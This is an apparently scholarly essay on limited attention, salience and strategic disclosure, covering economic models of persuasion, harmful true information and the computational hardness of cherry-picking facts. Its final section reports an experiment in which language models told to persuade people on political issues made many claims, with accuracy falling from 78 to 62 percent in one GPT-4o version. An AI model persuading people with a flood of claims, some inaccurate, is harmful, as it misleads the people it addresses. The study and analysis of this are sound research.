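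Most of these models also give the receiver complete confidence in her starting probabilities. Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Information Is Too Much?* (2025) describes a model by Lars Peter Hansen, Jianjun Miao and Hao Xing that drops this assumption. In this model, people who doubt their estimates consider a wider range of possibilities and gather more information, so that their decision will still be good if the estimates are wrong. This could protect someone who has wrongly ruled out a state, but it would not obviously help someone who overrates a source, since she might respond to her doubts by consulting that source more.

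Finally, the receiver must give whatever she perceives its correct weight, which the inspector failed to do when she overrated the remark. A rationally inattentive receiver might perceive the remark vaguely or not at all, but she would account for the vagueness, so the remark could not mislead her on average. The theory models limited attention but not misjudgment of evidence.

### Models in which the stimulus directs attention

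Other economists start from the bottom-up processes that psychologists study. In *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021), a feature of an option is salient if it contrasts with the alternatives, differs surprisingly from what the person remembers, or is prominent in the display or in memory. Salient features attract attention automatically, and people then give them too much weight.

In the simplest version, an option has several attributes, and its true value is a weighted sum of them:

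V = π₁a₁ + π₂a₂ + ...

Each a is the size of an attribute, and each π is the weight that attribute deserves. For a laptop, the attributes might be quality and price, with price counting negatively. Salience replaces the correct weights with distorted ones. How much an attribute stands out depends on how it compares with the average across the available options, so adding or removing a third laptop can change how a buyer values the first two.

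Suppose one laptop has quality worth $900 to a buyer and costs $800, while a plainer one has quality worth $700 and costs $550. The plainer laptop would leave her $150 better off, and the other only $100. But if the expensive laptop's attractive design makes her give quality more than 1.25 times its proper weight, she buys that one and ends up $50 worse off than she could have been, even though she has no false beliefs about either laptop.

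Bordalo and colleagues conclude that true information can leave people worse off. A salesman who truthfully tells a customer that smartphones can break, and then sells him overpriced insurance, leaves him worse off. An accurate comparison between a company and the early Google can lead to a bad investment. In this theory, the customer cannot choose the constant perception beforehand. The salesman's remark changes the weights, and the customer decides using the changed weights. His payoff can therefore be lower with the information than without it.

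The two kinds of model overlap. Bordalo and colleagues think that goals and salience compete, and that goals often override salience. They give the example of an experienced driver, who is not usually distracted when someone suddenly appears on the pavement. On the other side, Maćkowiak and colleagues concede that attention often depends on forces that are easier to understand outside a rational model.

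The theories can also predict the same behaviour. A rationally inattentive buyer attends more to attributes that vary a lot, because they are more likely to affect which option is best. If prices differ widely and she studies them closely, she may be responding to the contrast, or she may have learned that prices are worth studying. To distinguish the theories, a test has to change either the incentives or the display while holding the other fixed.

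### Changing the incentives

Laboratory tests of rational inattention mostly vary how much a correct answer is worth. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) recorded how often people chose each option in each state to check whether any cost of attention could explain their choices. In simple cases, people adjusted their attention to the incentives as the theory requires.

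Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also found that people adjusted their attention to incentives. They point out that this counts against theories in which attention is fixed and people just make random errors. But the adjustments did not fit an attention cost proportional to mutual information. People seemed to respond to incentives more flexibly than that cost implies, and they found some states harder to tell apart than others.

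A task in which people judge which of two colours is more common among 100 balls shows why. In one version, either 49 or 51 of the balls are red, and in another, either 10 or 90 are. Both versions have two equally likely states, so the formula for the example above gives 88 percent accuracy in both, but people find the first far harder. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that mutual information would suit the task better if people could ask someone which colour was more common, because that question is equally easy in both versions. An inspector can sometimes ask such a question, but she often has to look for herself.

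Field studies agree with the laboratory tests on incentives. In *Behavioral Inattention*, Gabaix (2017) collected estimates of how much attention people give to less visible parts of a price, such as taxes, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full attention). The average was 0.44, and people gave more attention when the hidden part was a larger share of the price. This is consistent with people saving their attention for what matters, though a large charge may also be more noticeable.

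These findings support the idea that people control their attention to some extent, and they do not depend on detailed assumptions about how hard information is to process. But in experiments of this kind, processing more helps people answer correctly. Someone who responds well to a reward for looking may still be unable to avoid looking when looking would harm her.

### Separating people from situations

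In *Individual and contextual effects of attention in risky choice*, Hirmas, Engelmann and van der Weele (2024) looked for both kinds of attention in the same decisions. They tracked the eyes of 91 students who each accepted or rejected 160 gambles. Each gamble offered an equal chance of gaining 20 to 38 units or losing 13 to 27, with the two amounts shown on opposite sides of a screen. One of the decisions counted for real money.

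The researchers divided each person's looking time into two parts. The person's average time on gains and on losses across all the gambles represented their goals and habits. Deviations from that average on a particular gamble represented the influence of the situation, because only the amounts and their positions changed between gambles.

Hirmas and colleagues found that people who on average looked longer at losses than at gains also tended to give losses more weight in their decisions, with a correlation of about 0.37. People's average attention helped to predict their choices, and departures from that average improved the predictions modestly. The effects of these departures depended on the statistical model. In one version, they affected the weight on gains but not on losses, and in another they affected the weight on losses but not on gains. The effects of average attention were stable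 across models.

This is weaker evidence for chosen attention than it may seem. A person may always look longer at losses because they upset her, without having decided that they are more useful to study. Hirmas and colleagues acknowledge that the division rests on untested assumptions. For example, if someone deliberately looks longer at losses above a certain size, the method counts part of her strategy as an effect of the situation. The display was also plain, and they expect a design with more conspicuous features to reveal larger effects of the situation.

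Other experiments they review give a rough idea of the size of these effects. In a study of snack choices, Towal and colleagues found that a snack's value had about three times as much influence as its visual salience. Ghaffari and Fiedler manipulated which option people looked at last before making a moral choice and estimated that this accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in decisions.

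### Whether looking changes the choice

In many eye-movement experiments, people tend to choose the option they look at most. This evidence is hard to interpret because people may look at an option for longer after they have begun to prefer it. A popular explanation is that attention multiplies value, so a person discounts whatever she is not looking at.

Two recent papers cast doubt on this explanation. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which hungry people rated snacks and then chose between pairs of them. If attention multiplied value, the last look should predict the choice better when both snacks were attractive, and people should look especially long at the chosen snack when they chose against their own ratings. The data supported neither prediction. They also did not fit recent models in which people direct their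 gaze optimally to learn which snack is better.

Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) tested the same explanation with losses. If people discount the option they are not looking at, a loss should seem smaller when they look away from it, so they should prefer the option they look at less when every option is a loss. In two eye-tracking experiments, people instead favoured the option they looked at longer, whether it involved gains or losses. Attention and choice are clearly connected, but a longer look is weak evidence that attention caused the choice and even weaker evidence that it made the choice worse.

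Experiments that manipulate the display avoid much of this difficulty. In *How top-down and bottom-up attention modulate risky choice* (2021), people chose between a certain payoff and a random draw from eight numbers on a screen. The numbers appeared in different type sizes, which did not affect their chance of being drawn. The highest numbers and those in the largest type influenced choices the most.

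In a further experiment, the researchers added a number in large type that could not be drawn. It drew people's eyes but did not affect their choices, so capturing attention was not enough to distort their decisions. However, they knew this number was worthless and could exclude it by a simple rule. The large numbers that did sway them were possible outcomes and deserved some weight, like the inspector's remark. Conspicuousness seems to do more harm when it leads people to give a relevant fact too much weight than when it draws attention to an irrelevant one.

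Conlon (2024), in *Attention, Information, and Persuasion*, held information constant. Participants repeatedly decided whether to buy imaginary goods with several attributes. Conlon chose at random when to tell them the value of a desirable attribute, sometimes when they already knew it and could see that the message was redundant. They paid much more attention to that attribute and less to the others, and on average they became more willing to buy. Conlon preregistered the experiment, which reduces the risk that the result was picked from many.

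A rationally inattentive buyer who had not studied an attribute would assume that it had its usual value, so messages about it would lower her demand about as often as they raised it. Conlon's participants instead behaved as if an attribute they were not thinking about did not exist, so correcting an overly optimistic belief could increase their demand. Suppose a buyer thinks a feature is worth $10 but considers it in only half of her decisions, so that it adds $5 on average to what she would pay. If someone tells her that it is really worth $8, and she then considers it every time, it adds $8, and she buys more even though her belief is less favourable. A seller who understood this could influence her by choosing which true fact to repeat.

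## When the sender shapes what is processed

A seller who raises demand by repeating a well-chosen fact influences what the buyer processes. Economists have mainly studied this kind of influence on rationally inattentive receivers, who know how the sender chooses his messages and decide how closely to read them. A sender can lead such a receiver to make mistakes that benefit him, but he cannot leave her worse off than if he had told her nothing.

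### A model of an assistant and a boss

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether an assistant should give the boss all the details or only a summary. Their model has five steps:

1. Chance determines the state, which is the value to the boss of acting, for example by funding a project. The value may be negative. If she does not act, she gets 0.
2. The sender, who is the assistant in this case, commits to a rule that fixes which message he will send in each state. The rule may distinguish every state or give several states the same message.
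3. The boss learns the rule, but not yet the message, and chooses how her perception will depend on the message.
4. The message arrives, she perceives it more or less accurately, and she decides whether to act.
5. Both receive their payoffs. The sender's payoff combines the boss's payoff with a reward he gets whenever she acts, and the weights on the two determine how far he shares her aims.

The boss's attention cost is proportional to the mutual information between the message and her perception. It therefore covers everything she tracks in the message, including details unrelated to the state, so a sender who pads his reports makes them harder to follow closely.

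### When the sender wants good decisions

Suppose projects are worth 6, 2, −2 or −6 to the boss, all equally likely, and each nat she processes costs her 1. If the assistant reports the exact value, the logit rule implies she decides correctly 99.8 percent of the time when 6 is at stake, but only 88 percent when 2 is. Her mistakes lower her payoff by 0.127 per project on average.

The assistant could instead report only whether a project is good or bad. A good project is then worth 4 on average and a bad one −4, so every report seems important enough for the decision maker to read carefully. She decides correctly 98 percent of the time, and her mistakes reduce her payoff by an average of only 0.072 per project.

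She also processes more information with the summary, 0.60 nats instead of 0.50. After subtracting the effort of attention, her payoff falls from 1.37 to 1.33, so she would have preferred the exact figures. The assistant prefers the summary because he cares about her decisions and does not have to do the reading. Strictly speaking, the exact figures are harmful true information, because she decides worse with them than with the summary. But she could have read them as just "good" or "bad", and she chose to save the effort.

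*Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) concludes that an assistant who shares the boss's aims should give states with medium and high stakes the same message and fully reveal those with low stakes. Adding low-stakes projects to the shared message would make it less important on average, so the boss would read it less carefully. For example, if projects were worth 2, 0.5, −0.5 or −2, reporting only "good" or "bad" would raise her loss from mistakes from 0.21 to 0.28. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel describes the result as giving the receiver a definite recommendation when the right choice is clear and details to study when it is not.

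This policy works only if the boss trusts the assistant to follow his rule. Once he knows a project has modest value, he would like to call it vital so that she reads the report closely. She would expect this and discount what he said. Bloedel and Segal find that without a commitment, he can credibly tell her at most whether acting is better than not acting, even though they want the same decisions.

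The result changes if the boss has a fixed capacity for attention and cannot save effort by using less of it. A sender who shares her aims should then always disclose everything. Bloedel and Segal's justification is that "Receiver has free disposal of information, so give him largest feasible set". The boss can use the same capacity to form any perception from the full report that a summary would have allowed. She and the sender now agree completely about how to use that capacity, so he has no reason to limit her choice.

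### One issue or several

Bloedel and Segal also find that full disclosure is always best for a sender who shares the receiver's aims if there are only two states, even if the receiver can save effort. With three or more states, withholding some information is sometimes better. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) proves a similar result for a receiver whose cost depends on what she learns about the state, not on which message she learns it from. Full information is best in every decision problem only if there is a single issue, as there is with two states. The receiver can then only learn more or less about which state holds, but with more states she also decides which differences between them to study, and a well-meaning sender may remove some of those differences so that she concentrates on others.

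*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) illustrates this with a teacher and a student. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number between −1 and 1 and loses points equal to the square of his error. The teacher cares only about the student's score, while the student also cares about the effort of studying.

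Suppose the three answers are equally likely and the student's attention cost, a parameter in the model, is 1. If the teacher gives him all the answers, he does not make the effort to learn which questions are uncertain. He learns only whether each question leans towards true or false, with the uncertain ones split evenly between the two groups, and answers 2/3 or −2/3. He loses 0.22 points per question on average.

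The teacher can improve the student's score by presenting every uncertain question as false. The student then learns which answers are true and answers −1/2 to everything else, which reduces his average loss to 0.17. At somewhat lower attention costs, the teacher does better by presenting some of the true and false answers as uncertain. She should reveal everything when the cost is 0.5 or less, and nothing she reveals will persuade him to study when it is above 2.

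This teacher misleads her student about particular questions, but he knows her rule and allows for it. He can also ignore her lessons, so he studies them only because he expects to gain.

### When the sender wants a particular decision

A sender whose aims oppose the decision maker's may prefer to add detail. Suppose a promoter earns a fee whenever the boss funds one of the four kinds of project in the first example. He describes the projects worth 6 and 2 only as good. If he describes the others only as bad, she funds 1.8 percent of them by mistake.

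If the promoter reports exactly how bad each bad project is, the decision maker funds 13 percent of those worth −2 and 0.3 percent of those worth −6, or 6.6 percent of the bad projects overall. She reads less carefully for the difference between a good project and a slightly bad one because she loses less by confusing them. Telling her more of the truth more than triples her mistaken approvals. Bloedel and Segal find more generally that a sender with opposed aims may distract the receiver with detailed information about the states in which the two disagree on what she should do.

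Her decisions are still far better than they would be without reports. Before the cost of attention, she earns 1.90 per project with the detailed bad news and 1.93 without the detail. With no reports, she would expect 0, whether she funded every project or none.

Such a sender must also give the receiver enough reason to read. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies a receiver who chooses how much effort to put into seeing a message. More effort makes her more likely to see it, and if she misses it, she decides using her initial beliefs. In the applications Dall'Ara considers, the sender does best to reveal unfavourable states exactly and send the same message for all sufficiently favourable ones.

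For example, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer wants it only if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. If reading takes her no effort, the seller can call the product good whenever its quality is above 0.5. The average quality of such products is 0.75, so she is just willing to buy, and he sells half the time.

But his message is worth nothing to her, because its only effect is to make her buy when she is indifferent. If reading it took effort equivalent to 0.02, she would stop reading. To keep her reading, he has to call the product good only when its quality is above 0.6. The average quality of the products he calls good is then 0.8, and he sells 40 percent of the time. She gains 0.05 on each of those purchases, or 0.02 overall, which just offsets her effort. This is a simplified case with a single kind of buyer, but Dall'Ara proves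 that a small effort of attention also leads the seller to reveal more when he does not know how much effort the buyer needs or what her standards are.

### Deliberate overload

A seller has less reason to attract attention when the customer already intends to buy. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, considers a customer who will buy unless she discovers something unfavourable. One aspect of the product affects her payoff, and any number of others do not. She does not know which one matters, and she can study only two in depth. She can check whether an aspect is relevant before studying it, but each check takes some effort.

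If the law does not require disclosure, the seller says nothing. If it requires him to mention the relevant aspect, he mentions many irrelevant ones as well. When he lists 100 aspects and the customer picks two at random, she has a 2 percent chance of finding the one that matters. Checking them one by one until she found it would take about 50 checks on average, which may be more effort than the discovery is worth. As it becomes easier for the seller to mention aspects, he adds more of them, until the customer is as uninformed as she was before the law.

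Persson cites an analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest American banks, whose disclosure statements had a median length of 111 pages. None of the banks put the key information about fees on a single page. These findings fit the model, but length alone is weak evidence that the banks meant to hide their fees, because a bank that feared lawsuits might also write a long document.

Persson argues that if a law required sellers to explain their products simply, they might respond by making the products themselves more complicated. A landlord can replace a single rent with separate charges for maintenance, parking and laundry, each described in plain language. A tenant who has time to examine only two charges then learns little about the total. As it becomes easier for the landlord to divide the price, her expected payoff falls to what she would get by renting without any information.

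In other cases, a seller may want the customer to learn something. In Linhares and Monte's *Strategic Obfuscation* (2025), a firm chooses how much effort its product information takes to process. It sometimes makes partial learning easy enough to keep the customer interested, but leaves her uninformed enough to make mistakes that benefit the firm.

### Holding attention for its own sake

The owner of a website that sells advertising may care less about what users decide than about how long they stay. Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, study a platform that controls what a user learns and when. The user can process information only so fast, dislikes delay and can leave at any time. She would leave satisfied if the platform gave her the most useful content at once, but she would not come at all if she expected never to find anything useful.

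A policy that Hébert and Zhong call dilution always maximizes the platform's profit. The platform sends a highly informative message at a rare and unpredictable moment. Until the message arrives, the user remains exactly as uncertain as she was at the start, so staying looks just as worthwhile.

In their numerical example, she chooses between two acts, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. She also loses 2 for each unit of time she spends, and she can process one nat in that time. If she controlled the information, she would stop when she was 73 percent sure, after 0.11 units of time on average, and her net gain would be 0.24. The platform instead keeps her until she is about 92 percent sure, which takes about 0.42 units of time. The extra time lowers her payoff by more than the extra accuracy raises it, and her net gain falls to zero.

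Her decision is therefore more accurate than it would have been if she had controlled the information. She loses time to the platform, but that loss falls outside the definition of harmful true information.

Hébert and Zhong also consider a platform that earns money only when the user takes in content irrelevant to her decision, such as advertisements. Under their assumptions, it gives her exactly the useful information she would have chosen, mixed with irrelevant content. They assume she takes in both, and interpret this as the result of advertisements that look like ordinary content. This is close to attention capture, but her processing speed limits how much the platform can send her. She can also still leave, so the platform has to include enough useful content to make up for the time the rest takes.

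The platform can take her entire gain only by sending information in rare, decisive messages. In one variant of the model, where it can change her beliefs only gradually, she gets the outcome she would have chosen herself.

### Competition between senders

A receiver with more than one source can turn to another if the first withholds too much. In *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2021) study two firms that each decide how much to reveal about their product's quality. The consumer wants the better product and can process as little of each firm's information as she likes.

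Suppose a buyer choosing between two firms is already 95 percent sure that the first firm's product is good. Learning about the second can improve her chance of buying a good product by at most 5 percentage points. If studying a product takes enough effort, she does best to study only one firm, even if both disclose everything. A firm that withheld information would gain nothing, because she could study its rival and choose equally well. Both firms can therefore settle on giving her at least as much information as she wants to process.

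This result depends on information taking effort to process. If it took none, the consumer would want all the information from both firms, and neither could fully replace the other. Jain and Whitmeyer note that full disclosure would then be unstable. A single firm facing an inattentive consumer would also withhold information.

Persson finds that competition can leave a consumer worse off when she has trouble finding the good sellers. At first, as contacting her becomes cheaper, more good sellers approach her and she benefits. Then sellers of worse products join them, and she has to spend effort telling them apart. Eventually they send so many messages that she gives up and chooses at random. Each seller ignores how his message makes the others harder to find.

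Persson cites a Swedish pension reform that offered people 456 funds. A third of the people made no active choice and stayed in the default fund. They may have felt overwhelmed, as she suggests, but they may also have trusted the government to choose a good default.

The two models differ mainly in what the consumer knows at the start. In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, she has two sources and sees how much each one offers when she visits it. In Persson's market, she has to use attention to find out which sellers deserve more of it, and additional sellers make this harder. Persson also shows that a seller who does not want his product examined benefits when another seller takes up the consumer's attention.

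### Why these receivers keep their guarantee

All these receivers can still choose the constant perception, which guarantees them at least the result they would get with no information. The boss can ignore the promoter's reports, Persson's customer can buy without reading, and the platform's user can leave. They know how the sender chooses his messages, so they accept the messages only if they expect to do at least as well as they would without them.

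The sender's policy may still leave the receiver much worse off than another disclosure policy would. Hébert and Zhong's platform leaves her with no net gain.

Jain and Whitmeyer (2019) state the necessary assumption in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, an earlier version of their paper. They write that "the act of garbling *per se* is costless", where garbling information means replacing it with a less precise version. In their example, a doctor's effort depends on the research she reads, however much the drug company publishes. The assumption is reasonable when she can leave a journal unopened, but less so when the company's representative is already telling her about a trial.

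Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience*, model a less careful audience, whose members may overlook what a firm discloses or fail to consider why it has stayed silent. As a result, the audience is too optimistic about firms. In the abstract of the same paper under its other title, *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, they add that the audience's beliefs depend on how conspicuous a disclosed fact is. They also conclude that a law requiring more disclosure can make these beliefs less accurate and leave the audience worse off.

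If a receiver cannot choose what to process, a true fact can harm her decision. It can take up attention she needs for other facts, or it can get more weight than it deserves, and these two harms have different limits.

### Crowding out

Crowding out occurs when one fact uses attention that the receiver needed for another. In the two-state example, she processed 0.33 nats and chose correctly 88 percent of the time. Suppose her capacity is now fixed at 0.33 nats and an irrelevant fact takes up half of it. She has about 0.16 nats left for the state, and her accuracy falls to 78 percent.

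If the fact took up three-quarters of her capacity, she would still be right 70 percent of the time. The first half of her capacity raises her accuracy from 50 to 78 percent, and the second half raises it only to 88. A small distraction therefore reduces accuracy only slightly for someone with plenty of capacity, but can reduce it much more for someone busier.

Even if the irrelevant fact took all her capacity, her accuracy would fall only to 50 percent, the same as with no information. Good's theorem still applies to whatever she perceives, as long as she weighs it correctly. The fact is harmful true information because she would have decided better without it, but the messages as a whole cannot leave her worse off than receiving none.

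This reverses the result about full disclosure under a fixed capacity. A well-meaning sender who withheld the irrelevant fact would raise the receiver's accuracy from 78 to 88 percent. The example has only two states, and with two states full disclosure was best even when the receiver could save effort. Bloedel and Segal's argument fails here because the receiver can no longer treat the full report as if it were the shorter one.

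### Overweighting

Overweighting can leave the receiver worse off than if she had no information. In the two-state example, a single overweighted fact cannot do this, because the two states start out equally likely. Even if she relied entirely on a weak fact, she would be right more often than chance.

The inspector has more to lose because her initial beliefs already favour the better act, and overrating the remark about the earlier batch takes her from 0 to −0.18. More attention to the remark would not help her if she still overrated it, since she already understands it.

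The two harms can also reinforce each other. The laboratory test is worth 0.39 to an inspector who reads it correctly. If she reads both the test and the remark, she still expects 0.39, even though she overrates the remark. After a failed test, the overrated remark raises her probability only to 0.47, short of the 0.8 she needs to approve. After a pass, she should approve anyway.

Now suppose that the remark is on the first page and she spends so long on it that she never reaches the test result. If she gave the remark its correct weight, she would reject the product and her expected value would be 0, which is 0.39 less than if she had read the test result. Because she overrates the remark, she approves the product, and her expected value falls by a further 0.18 to −0.18. A sender who wants approval can therefore gain from making the remark prominent, even if it would not have changed her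 decision had she also read the test result. More time would solve the problem in this case, because she would reach the test result and it would keep her from approving a product that had failed. More time would not help if the file contained no such result, because she would still overrate the remark.

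## What changes when the sender is more capable than the receiver

A sender who wants to put the most persuasive remark on the first page has to know which remark that is. The models in which receivers keep their guarantee assume that the sender finds his best policy without effort and that the receiver knows what that policy is. Real senders have to search for persuasive facts, and some can search far better than the people they address.

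A more capable sender might find combinations of true facts that the receiver would never have put together herself, or supply more facts than she can check. Research on computational complexity deals with finding such combinations, while recent experiments with AI systems mostly provide evidence about the quantity of facts.

### Finding persuasive facts and being moved by them

People often accept a persuader's account of facts that they could have looked up themselves. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, explains this by arguing that persuasive selections of facts are hard to find but easy to adopt. The sender in this argument has a collection of facts and wants to raise the receiver's belief in a claim to some threshold p. The question is whether he can choose a set R from his facts so that

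P(claim | R) ≥ p

The receiver updates correctly on the facts in R but draws no conclusion from what the sender leaves out.

According to Wojtowicz's theorem, this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if someone can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a quick way to solve it would also give a quick way to solve every other problem in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data could check a list of 300 names, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a list than trying every group.

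### A theft with eight suspects

A small example shows how a selection of facts can be hard to find and easy to adopt. The owner of a warehouse is investigating a theft. Her suspects are three employees (e1, e2 and e3), four suppliers (s1 to s4) and a burglar (b), who is in fact the thief. She gives each employee a weight of 4, each supplier 5 and the burglar 1. The weights add up to 33, so the probability that an employee did it starts at 12/33, or 36 percent. Three witnesses have each made a true statement:

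- Statement 1 clears e1, s1 and s2.
- Statement 2 clears e2, s3 and s4.
- Statement 3 clears e3, s2 and s3.

An investigator wants the owner to blame an employee, and he decides which statements she sees.

| Statements she sees | Suspects left | Belief that an employee did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | All eight | 12/33 = 36% |
| Any one | Two employees, two suppliers, b | 8/19 = 42% |
| 1 and 2 | e3, b | 4/5 = 80% |
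| 1 and 3 | e2, s4, b | 4/10 = 40% |
| 2 and 3 | e1, s1, b | 4/10 = 40% |
| All three | b | 0% |

Each statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.27 on its own, so the investigator cannot pick the best pair by looking at them one at a time. Once the owner has seen statement 1, the ratio for statement 2 rises to 5.5, while the ratio for statement 3 falls to 0.92, so statement 3 counts slightly against the claim. The investigator has to try the combinations, and their number grows from eight with three statements to more than a billion with thirty.

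The owner's task is much easier. Given statements 1 and 2, she crosses off six names and compares the two that are left. Her arithmetic is correct and both statements are true, yet she ends up 80 percent sure of something false. She needs statement 3, which clears e3, to discover that the first two misled her.

Wojtowicz compares persuasion to mathematical proof, which is also easier to check than to find. Someone who has checked a proof knows that the theorem is true, but the owner has checked only that two statements make it likely that an employee is guilty. She still knows nothing about the statement she has not seen.

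### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The 2024 proof does not quite establish the theorem. It starts from exact cover, the NP-complete problem of choosing sets that together contain every element exactly once. At one step, Wojtowicz shows that no element belongs to all the chosen sets and concludes that no two of them overlap. But every two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} overlap, even though no element belongs to all three.

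Another weakness of the construction is that the sender does best by reporting every fact, which requires no search. None of the facts rules out the state in which the claim is true, so each additional fact can only raise the receiver's belief in the claim or leave it unchanged.

The theft suggests a repair, because there every statement also clears an employee and so costs the investigator some of his case. The repaired proof starts from set cover, an NP-complete problem that asks whether k or fewer sets from a collection of n can together contain every element. Each element becomes a supplier. Each set becomes a statement that clears the suppliers in it and one employee of its own. If an employee has weight a, the burglar b and a supplier w, then r statements that leave u suppliers under suspicion produce a belief of

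a(n − r) ÷ [ a(n − r) + b + wu ]

Let the threshold be the value of this formula when r = k and u = 0, with k smaller than n. Using more than k statements clears too many employees for the belief to reach the threshold. If w is greater than bk/(n − k), leaving even one supplier under suspicion also keeps the belief below the threshold. The investigator can therefore succeed only if k or fewer statements clear all the suppliers, which is the set cover question. A quick way of finding persuasive selections would also solve set cover quickly, so the theorem holds. In the theft, n is 3, k is 2 and the threshold is 80 percent.

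### How much protection the difficulty gives

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many real cases are easy. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking takes little effort when the facts are independent measurements. Suppose that 20 measurements scatter around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The sender only has to sort them and report the five highest, which will average about 1.2. A receiver who takes these for a random sample will see strong evidence that the true average is above 0, since 1.2 is about 2.7 standard errors away. Finding a misleading selection becomes hard when facts change one another's meaning, as the witness statements do.

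Other models of persuasion contain both computationally hard and easy cases. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies a sender who can show only evidence that exists, such as a job candidate's grades. If the sender commits to a rule for choosing evidence, finding even a roughly optimal rule can be NP-hard. But the best rule becomes easy to compute if some message, such as silence, is available in every state. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) likewise finds that the difficulty depends on how the problem describes the probabilities.

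Nobody has proved that the search must be slow, even in the hardest cases. A quick method would exist if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt this, but the question is still open. Wojtowicz makes the stronger claim that the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts, which NP-completeness alone does not imply.

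The usual support for such statements was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

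The refutation removes an argument that the search must take exponential time, but it does not provide a faster search. Fortnow notes that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and the same may be true of persuasion. The algorithm also has no practical use at present, since by Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in a computer's memory.

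A sender needs only a selection that is good enough in the case before him, even if his method sometimes fails or a better selection exists. Fortnow asks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) what people could do if P equalled NP, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means. If other methods are this good in practice, receivers should not rely on worst-case hardness to protect them.

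The receiver does not always need to search. If the owner could read all three statements, she would use them all and conclude that the burglar did it. Only someone who wants to reach a chosen conclusion has to search for facts that lead to it. So when all the facts are public, even a highly skilled sender could not mislead a receiver who could process everything by selecting which facts to show her. But a bounded receiver who has time to read only ten pages out of several hundred depends on whoever picks those ten.

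### Learning from what the sender leaves out

The owner could also protect herself by asking why the investigator had shown her some statements and not others. Suppose she gains 3 from questioning the staff if an employee did it and loses 2 otherwise, so questioning them is worthwhile when she thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that an employee did it. With no statements, she puts that chance at 36 percent, so she does nothing and gets 0.

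The investigator always shows her whichever true statements raise her belief the most, and chooses the lower-numbered one if two are equally good. If the thief is e3 or the burglar, statements 1 and 2 are both true and he shows her both. If the thief is anyone else, at least one of those two is false, and he does best by showing her a single statement, which takes her to 42 percent. Whoever the thief is, she ends up above 40 percent and questions her staff. Her expected result is

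(3 × 12 − 2 × 21) ÷ 33 = −0.18

Every statement she sees is true, but she would have done better without them, so they are harmful true information.

If the owner knew the investigator's rule, she could infer from seeing only statement 1 that statement 2 is false, since he would otherwise have included it. That would leave e2, s3 and s4 as suspects, and her belief would fall to 4/14, or 29 percent. She would then question her staff only when she saw two statements, and her expected result would rise to 0.30.

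Even so, knowing the rule does not prevent her from being wrong when the burglar is the thief. The investigator would leave out statement 3 whether it was true or false, so she learns nothing from its absence, and 80 percent is the correct belief given her information. She will be wrong through bad luck in one case out of five.

To learn from the investigator's silence, though, she has to work out what he would have shown her for each possible thief. She can do this on paper with three statements, but with thirty she would have to repeat his search through a billion combinations for every suspect. A sender who searches much better than the receiver can therefore also make his silence hard to interpret. She could be suspicious of everything he shows her, but then, as before, she wouldn't know how much to discount it.

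### More claims, more persuasion

Experiments with AI systems can compare senders of different ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points, more than any of the seven other strategies, which included storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values.

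The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. A model's size mattered less. Ten times as much training computation predicted a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training.

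The instruction to use facts also made the claims less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because the number of false claims did not predict a larger effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling a model to make up information also did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because doing so raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

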